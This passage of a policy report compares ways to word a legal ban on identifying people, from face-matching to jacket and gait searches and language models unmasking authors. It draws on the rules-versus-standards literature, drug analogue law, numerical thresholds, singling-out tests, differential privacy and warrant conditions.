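A blind user might want to know which photographs in her own album show her late father. Under the 2023 rule, GPT-4V would refuse, because answering means saying whether two pictures show the same person. A model that used judgement instead of a fixed rule might help her, but it would then have to decide what to do for someone who told the same story but uploaded pictures of a former partner.

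## Ways to word a prohibition, tested on the same cases

Like a developer instructing a model, a lawmaker drafting a ban on face identification has to choose between a fixed rule and one that calls for judgement. The lawmaker also has to decide what the ban should name. Suppose five members of a city council each draft a one-sentence ban:

- Input ban: no system may take in images of people's faces.
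- Method ban: no system may match one face against others.
- Result ban: no system may establish who a person is, by any means.
- Purpose ban: no one may use a system in order to follow particular people or find out who they are.
- Threshold ban: no one may use a system that can correctly pick out more than half of the people in a test crowd of 1,000.

Whether a draft works depends on what the council wants. The table is for a council that wants to protect people's anonymity but doesn't object to a shop counting coats or police looking for a lost child. "Missed" means the draft allows something the council wants to stop, and "wrongly banned" means it bans something the council wants to allow.

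| Case | Input ban | Method ban | Result ban | Purpose ban | Threshold ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A camera matches faces to a watchlist | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Police search a city's cameras for a jacket | Missed if software blurs the heads | Missed | Missed until someone adds a name | Banned | Banned if people in the test keep their clothes on |
| Software recognises people by their gait | Missed if software blurs the heads | Missed | Banned if it compares them with named people | Banned | Depends on the test footage |
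| A shop counts customers by type of coat | Wrongly banned unless software blurs the heads | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the software can only count |
| Police look for a lost child by description | Wrongly banned unless software blurs the heads | Allowed | Wrongly banned | Wrongly banned | Wrongly banned if they use the jacket software |
| A language model names the author of an anonymous post | Missed | Missed | Banned | Banned if the user's aim is known | Banned, perhaps with the whole model |

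The input ban does badly because city cameras record heads along with coats. The shop and the police would have to blur the heads first, and the jacket search would still work nearly as well. The method ban blocks nothing on the list that should be allowed, but it doesn't cover any substitute for the face.

What the result ban covers depends on what it means to establish who someone is. A jacket search can produce thirty clips of the same man without naming him. The council could extend the ban to establishing that two images show the same person, but that would also ban a supermarket's queue timer. Even the original draft stops the search for the child, because finding out which of the children on camera she is counts as identification, though the police already know her name.

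The purpose ban has the same problem, because a wanted man and a lost child are both particular people whom the police want to find. The council could add an exception for missing people, as the EU's AI Act does. A purpose ban also doesn't cover a program that learns to recognise people when nobody wanted it to, like the transit agency's program in an earlier section.

The threshold ban applies to a system whatever people use it for, so the police could not use powerful jacket software even to find the child. The problem is worse for language models. In the test by Lermen and colleagues with 1,000 candidates, a method built from general-purpose models found 68% of the matching accounts, which is over the council's limit. If the council treated the model itself as the system, the ban would cover translation and coding as well as unmasking.

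### Rules, standards and technology-neutral law

Legal scholars describe part of this trade-off as a choice between rules and standards. According to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the difference is that lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, while a court settles a standard's content afterwards. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. The method ban is a rule. The purpose ban is closer to a standard, because a court has to work out afterwards what the user was trying to do.

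In Kaplow's comparison, a rule costs more to write because someone has to study the matter in advance, while a standard costs more to apply because everyone who acts under it, and every court that enforces it, has to work out what it requires. If a rule costs a government $1 million more to research than a standard would, but saves $2,000 each time someone has to decide whether a search is lawful, it pays for itself after 500 decisions. Face searches are common and much alike, so a rule suits them. A new substitute starts out rare and poorly understood, which favours a standard until there have been enough cases to write a rule.

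*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is decided, so a rule doesn't have to be crude. France's list of eight things that video software may detect is a rule, and it distinguishes detecting a fall from searching for a green jacket better than a vague standard would. Its drawback is that someone had to think of all eight in advance.

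Lawmakers also have to decide how closely to tie a ban to a technology. In *Structuring Techlaw*, Crootof and Ard illustrate the range with a park, where a law could forbid AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. They point out that this choice is separate from the one between rules and standards. A requirement to use leaf blowers courteously is a standard about one machine, while a nighttime limit of 50 decibels is a rule about every machine. The council's threshold ban is the same type of rule as the decibel limit.

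Koops (2006) cautiously defends neutral wording in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* Koops argues that legislation should avoid being tied to particular technologies, but only as far as people can still tell what the law requires. Koops suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at different levels of legislation and evaluating them periodically. The council could, for instance, forbid following people remotely in its ordinance, list the methods covered in a schedule, and review the list every two years.

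*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends that legal definitions describe what a system does rather than how it works, and that a non-specialist be able to tell from the text alone whether a system is covered. These recommendations conflict for re-identification, because anyone can see whether a program compares faces, but the text of a statute can't show whether searching for a jacket can single out one person in a city.

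Paul Ohm, a law professor, has argued against technology-neutral surveillance laws. One of his reasons, which Crootof and Ard quote, is that a law tied to one technology expires by itself. A law about telephones doesn't govern the internet, so lawmakers have to decide again when people move to the new technology. That is useful when lawmakers know little about what is coming, and they don't have to pick an arbitrary expiry date.

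When police switch from searching by face to searching by jacket, a ban on face matching doesn't cover the new search, which is lawful until the council acts. Under a scheme like the French one, where software may do only what the law lists, the same search is unlawful until the legislature adds it to the list. Ohm's argument therefore suits people who want protection better if the law starts from a prohibition and lists the exceptions.

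It also assumes that lawmakers will return to update the law. The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is a discouraging example. According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), the act's drafters tried to accommodate future technology but expected it to need updating within a decade or two, and forty years later it is sorely in need of an update.

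Narrow rules can also push people towards substitutes. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives the example of European law on genetically modified crops. The law targeted recombinant DNA technology, and seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random changes in a plant's genes. The resulting crops may carry similar or greater risks. The example is imperfect because breeders had already used mutagenesis for decades and the EU deliberately exempted it. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption to techniques with a long safety record.

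The same paper accepts rules about a specific technology when neutral rules are impractical, the harm is serious and attributable to that technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. It mentions face recognition as a possible example, citing Hartzog and Selinger's argument that the face has a unique role in identity and social life. Jacket searches weaken that case a little, because if police can follow a crowd home by its coats, the harm of being followed isn't attributable to face recognition alone. But unlike a coat, a face stays with its owner for life, so the argument still holds for searches over years.

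Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, prefers to leave new technologies to general law, which judges extend case by case. This avoids guessing how technology will develop, and some of the tests in the section on courts developed that way. But judges need a case, and people seldom learn that software has tracked them by their jacket. Litigation is also slow. The robbery in *Chatrie* was in 2019, and by the time the Supreme Court ruled in 2026, Google no longer kept the store of location records that the police had searched.

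### Banning equivalents: the designer-drug precedent

A drafter could keep the clear rule about faces and add a clause covering anything equivalent. Courts have applied such a clause in American drug law for decades. Federal law lists forbidden drugs by name, and in the 1980s chemists began selling slightly altered versions that weren't on the list. The Federal Analogue Act of 1986 covers substances "substantially similar" to listed ones. Right on Crime, a campaign for criminal justice reform, explains that the Act requires courts to treat these substances as controlled if they are meant for people to consume.

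The definition has three parts: the substance's chemical structure is substantially similar to that of a listed drug, its effect on the nervous system is substantially similar or greater, or the seller claims or intends that it has such an effect. Most courts require a similar structure together with either of the other two. In the case of Hodge, who had sold a mixture of candle wax and flour as crack cocaine, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia explained that if a seller's claim were enough by itself, candle wax would count as an analogue of cocaine.

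Chemists have no agreed measure of when two structures are substantially similar, so juries hear experts on each side and look at diagrams of the molecules. In 1992 a federal judge in Colorado threw out charges over the drug AET because chemists disagreed about whether it resembled the listed drugs, and an ordinary person could hardly have known. In 2004 the federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite result for a solvent that the body converts into the listed drug GHB. Each jury decides similarity separately, so the same substance can be an analogue in one trial and not in another.

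Courts have had as much trouble deciding what the seller must know. Stephen McFadden sold stimulant powders known as bath salts, labeled as not for human consumption and as containing no listed drugs or their analogues. The trial judge told the jury, in effect, that it didn't matter whether he knew the powders were legally controlled. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this instruction was wrong. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015), prosecutors must prove either that the defendant knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the specific features that make it an analogue.

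The government argued that no rational jury could have believed McFadden was unaware, but the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) left that question to the appeals court, which later upheld some of his convictions and overturned others. In *United States v. Demott*, the Second Circuit held that the Analogue Act is not unconstitutionally vague and that the evidence was sufficient, but it overturned two convictions because the jury instructions on knowledge were faulty.

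Prosecutors can also use the clause against people who try to comply. Two men who ran a shop in Oklahoma sold incense containing a synthetic form of cannabis. When police asked about the incense, the men offered to have it tested and to stop selling it until the results came back. Prosecutors charged them anyway. The appeals court overturned the convictions in 2015 because the jury had been allowed to infer, merely from the men's knowledge of the incense's effects, that they knew about its chemical structure.

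Suppose the council forbade face matching and anything substantially similar to it in operation and effect. A jacket search is similar in operation, since both programs turn pictures into lists of numbers and look for the closest match. Its effect is similar in a station but not across a city, so a court would have to decide which setting matters. A language model that names an author has a similar effect but works differently, so it would escape the ban. If either similarity were enough, the ban would cover the language model, but it might also cover a shop that counted coats with the same kind of network as face matching.

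Experts would probably disagree about whether Track is equivalent to face identification, as chemists did about AET. Veritone's claim that Track uses no biometric data resembles the label on McFadden's powders. A police department that relied on that claim could say it didn't know the tool was equivalent, unless its officers had read how the algorithm works.

The knowledge requirement caused trouble in the drug cases partly because people faced prison. A city can instead forbid its departments to buy equivalent tools and let a court order them to stop without proof of what anyone knew. It could also let departments and vendors ask for a ruling before a purchase, which the Oklahoma shopkeepers could not do.

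Congress has since tried another method for fentanyl. A July 2025 law permanently controls a whole family of related substances, defined by particular changes to the fentanyl molecule, so a chemist can tell in advance whether a substance belongs. Scientists objected that the family includes harmless substances and possibly some useful medicines. The council could define a family in the same way, for instance any software that compares numerical representations of people's bodies, clothes or belongings across cameras. This definition would cover the jacket and gait searches but not a program that only counts coats. It would still cover the lost child case and miss the anonymous author case.

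### Numerical limits

A threshold avoids arguments about similarity because it depends on what a tool can do. The council's draft sets the limit at identifying half the people in a test crowd of 1,000, and nearly every part of that limit requires a choice. The size of the crowd matters most. In an earlier example from the scaling law of Rocher and colleagues, a technique identified 80% of people among 1,000 but only about 21% among 10,000. The council's draft would ban that technique, but the same limit with a crowd of 10,000 would allow it.

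The test also has to specify who is in the crowd and what the operator starts with. Office workers in dark suits are harder to tell apart by their clothes than football fans from ten clubs. A jacket search will look strong if tested within one afternoon and weak if tested a week later. Police will sometimes search for people who aren't in the footage, so the test should include such searches and count the strangers the tool returns. The most defensible approach is probably to test the tool in the place and over the time span in which police plan to use it, and then again at the largest scale the software allows.

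Small tests are also imprecise. If a tool correctly picks out 5% of people in a test with 200 subjects, its true rate could plausibly be about 3% to 9%. A council that set a limit of 5% would have to say whether the vendor or the city bears the risk of that uncertainty.

Limiting each tool separately doesn't limit what people can do by combining them. Suppose one tool uses clothing and another uses movements, and each narrows a district of 10,000 people to about 100 possible matches. A guess from either list is right about 1% of the time. If the two kinds of information are independent, on average only about one other person fits both, and a guess is right about 63% of the time. Each tool would comply with a rule that guesses be right no more than 5% of the time, but a police department that owned both could identify most people in the district.

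*Privacy Nicks* (2024) raises a related objection. Privacy law sets its limits by what people expect, and people get used to more surveillance over time. A threshold could speed this up because every tool just below it would be officially acceptable. The council might later raise the threshold to match what people had come to tolerate.

Fagan proposes numerical caps for discrimination. A model's "proxy power" for race is the share of an outcome, such as loan repayment, that race indirectly explains through the model's other variables. Fagan argues that a lender choosing between two equally accurate models should use the one with less proxy power. Because small differences may be measurement error, he suggests that courts could eventually settle on a cap, such as 5%. A lender whose model was below the cap could stop looking for a better one. The lender should still choose a 4% model over an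 equally accurate 6% model, but a court would ignore differences between models that were both below 5%.

One way Fagan proposes to measure proxy power fails to detect a perfect proxy. An analyst measures how much of the variation in repayment the model explains, then adds race and sees how much the figure rises. If it rises from 65% to 70%, race explains 5%. But if the model already contains a perfect substitute for race, adding race doesn't raise the figure, so the test gives a score of zero. In Fagan's own example, a bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and numbers of joint accounts, which are predictive only because they indicate divorce. These two variables explain everything, so adding marital status doesn't raise the figure, although the bank is in effect using marital status. Fagan also describes a measure that combines each variable's correlation with the trait and its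 importance in the model. It would detect the bank's proxy, but he warns that it can produce errors.

Fagan thinks caps suit stable fields, such as university admissions and lending, where last year's data is a good guide to this year's decisions. Re-identification isn't stable, because software improves, crowds differ, and people dress differently in winter and summer. A cap on it would need new tests at least as often as vendors update their software.

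#### Singling out as a formal test

The computer scientists Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim proposed a more careful test in 2020 for the European legal idea of singling out. An attacker sees what an organisation has published about $n$ people and writes a description. The attacker succeeds if exactly one of the $n$ people fits it. Someone who has seen nothing can also succeed by luck. If a description fits each person with probability $w$, the chance that exactly one person fits is

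$$n\,w\,(1-w)^{n-1}$$

If a description has a $w = 1/n$ chance of fitting any given person, it has about a 37% chance of fitting exactly one person in a group of $n$. For example, "born on 30 April" has about that chance of fitting exactly one of 365 people, without harming anyone's privacy. Cohen and Nissim therefore count only descriptions so rare that they would almost never isolate someone by luck. Among 1,000 people, a description that fits one person in a billion would do so about once in a million attempts. If an attacker who has seen the published data can regularly isolate people with such descriptions, the data must have helped.

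They applied the test to k-anonymity, a common method that makes records coarser until each is identical to at least $k-1$ others, and found that it fails. The published details of a group are often so specific that almost nobody outside the data would fit them. An attacker can then add an arbitrary condition that one person in $k$ meets, which isolates somebody about 37% of the time. They also proved that publishing one exact count is safe but publishing enough of them together isn't.

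The test concerns published data, so it doesn't apply directly to a camera search, but its baseline is still useful. If a suspect is one of three passengers in a lift, a random guess will be right a third of the time, and a tool that does no better adds nothing. A regulator should therefore measure how much a tool improves on what an officer could do without it.

#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cohen and Nissim proved passes their test, limits what anyone can learn about one person from all the answers a system gives. The system adds random noise to its answers so that, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data and any set of answers $S$,

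$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Here $M$ is the system and $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget. A smaller budget means more noise and more protection. The budgets of separate answers about the same people add up, a property that a cap on each tool lacks. When the total budget is used up, the operator has to stop answering or add more noise.

The shop that counts coats could easily work this way. If it uses a budget of 0.1 for each day's counts, the noise changes each count by about ten coats on average, which hardly matters when it sees 300 wool coats a day. Someone who has no idea whether a particular customer came in that day could use the counts to guess correctly at most 52.5% of the time. If she comes every day for a month, the daily budgets add up to 3, and someone guessing whether she is a regular could be right up to 95% of the time. The shop would therefore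 have to limit its total budget for the month as well as for each day.

Of the six cases, a rule requiring differential privacy would allow only the coat count. It would rule out the jacket search and the search for the lost child, because both need to find out whether one particular person passed a camera, which differential privacy hides. Such a rule amounts to a result ban with a mathematical definition, and it suits statistics much better than searches.

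A statute that required differential privacy without setting a number for the budget would leave the most important decision to the organisation it regulates. The US Census Bureau used a total budget of 19.61 for the redistricting data from the 2020 census, and at that value the formula allows a ratio of more than 300 million. Real attacks may achieve far less than that bound allows, but the formula itself then guarantees almost nothing.

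### The price of broad wording, and conditions instead of a ban

Broad bans need exceptions, and these can grow until they largely determine what the law prohibits. Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans supplying anything for human consumption that can affect a person's mental state, but exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, medicines and food. A ban on identifying people would need a similar list of exceptions, because hospitals identify unconscious patients, banks check customers' identities, historians work out who wrote unsigned letters, and blind people ask an app who has come into the room.

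Drafters will forget some of these, and the people affected may be less able than a police force to lobby for an exception. San Francisco's accidental ban on phones that unlock by face was a small example, and the city could fix it quickly because its own staff used the phones. A broad ban also discourages lawful work that is close to what it prohibits. If the law were unclear, a researcher studying how pedestrians move through a station might avoid linking images at all, even if she planned to delete every link within the hour.

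Instead of banning the search, the council could require police to get a warrant before searching several cameras for a particular person, except in emergencies. Police could then look for the lost child at once, but would have to persuade a judge before looking for the suspect in the jacket. The shop would not need a warrant. This rule handles most of the table's cases better than any of the five bans, but it depends on judges refusing weak requests, and a judge who hears only from the police may not realize that the jacket is a common one.

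Restricting a search to one place and a few hours makes it both more accurate and less revealing. In the invented town from an earlier section, a description that almost certainly fitted only one person in a station would seldom have fitted only one person in the whole town. People who worry about wrongful arrests and people who worry about anonymity could therefore both support such a limit. It doesn't remove the privacy risk, since *Chatrie* recognised that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist.

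Police could also get round the time limit by running short searches back to back, since twelve two-hour searches cover a day. The limit should apply to the total time police spend following one person, whoever runs the searches, much as a privacy budget applies to all the answers together. To enforce this, police need a log of each search, the picture or description that started it, the cameras and hours it covered, and the reason for it.

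A log does little to prevent misuse unless someone outside the department reads it, because an officer looking for a former partner can type "investigation" as the reason. If the log also recorded whether each search found the right person, it would show the error rate on the city's own streets, which vendors' tests can't. The council could use those figures to decide whether to tighten the conditions.

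A prohibition could add a further condition based on Fagan's comparative rule, that a lender should drop a proxy when it can predict equally well without it. A shop that wants to count coats loses nothing by using software trained on types of garment instead of software trained to tell people apart. For the lost child, police could search for children in red coats near where she disappeared before searching the whole city.

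Conditions are hardest to attach to the language model. Its user may be anonymous, no judge is available during a conversation, and the model may receive only one part of a task that someone has split across several accounts. A developer could let only vetted customers, such as newspapers checking a source, use it to compare authors. But people can run open-weight models on their own computers, where the developer can't keep a log or withdraw permission.
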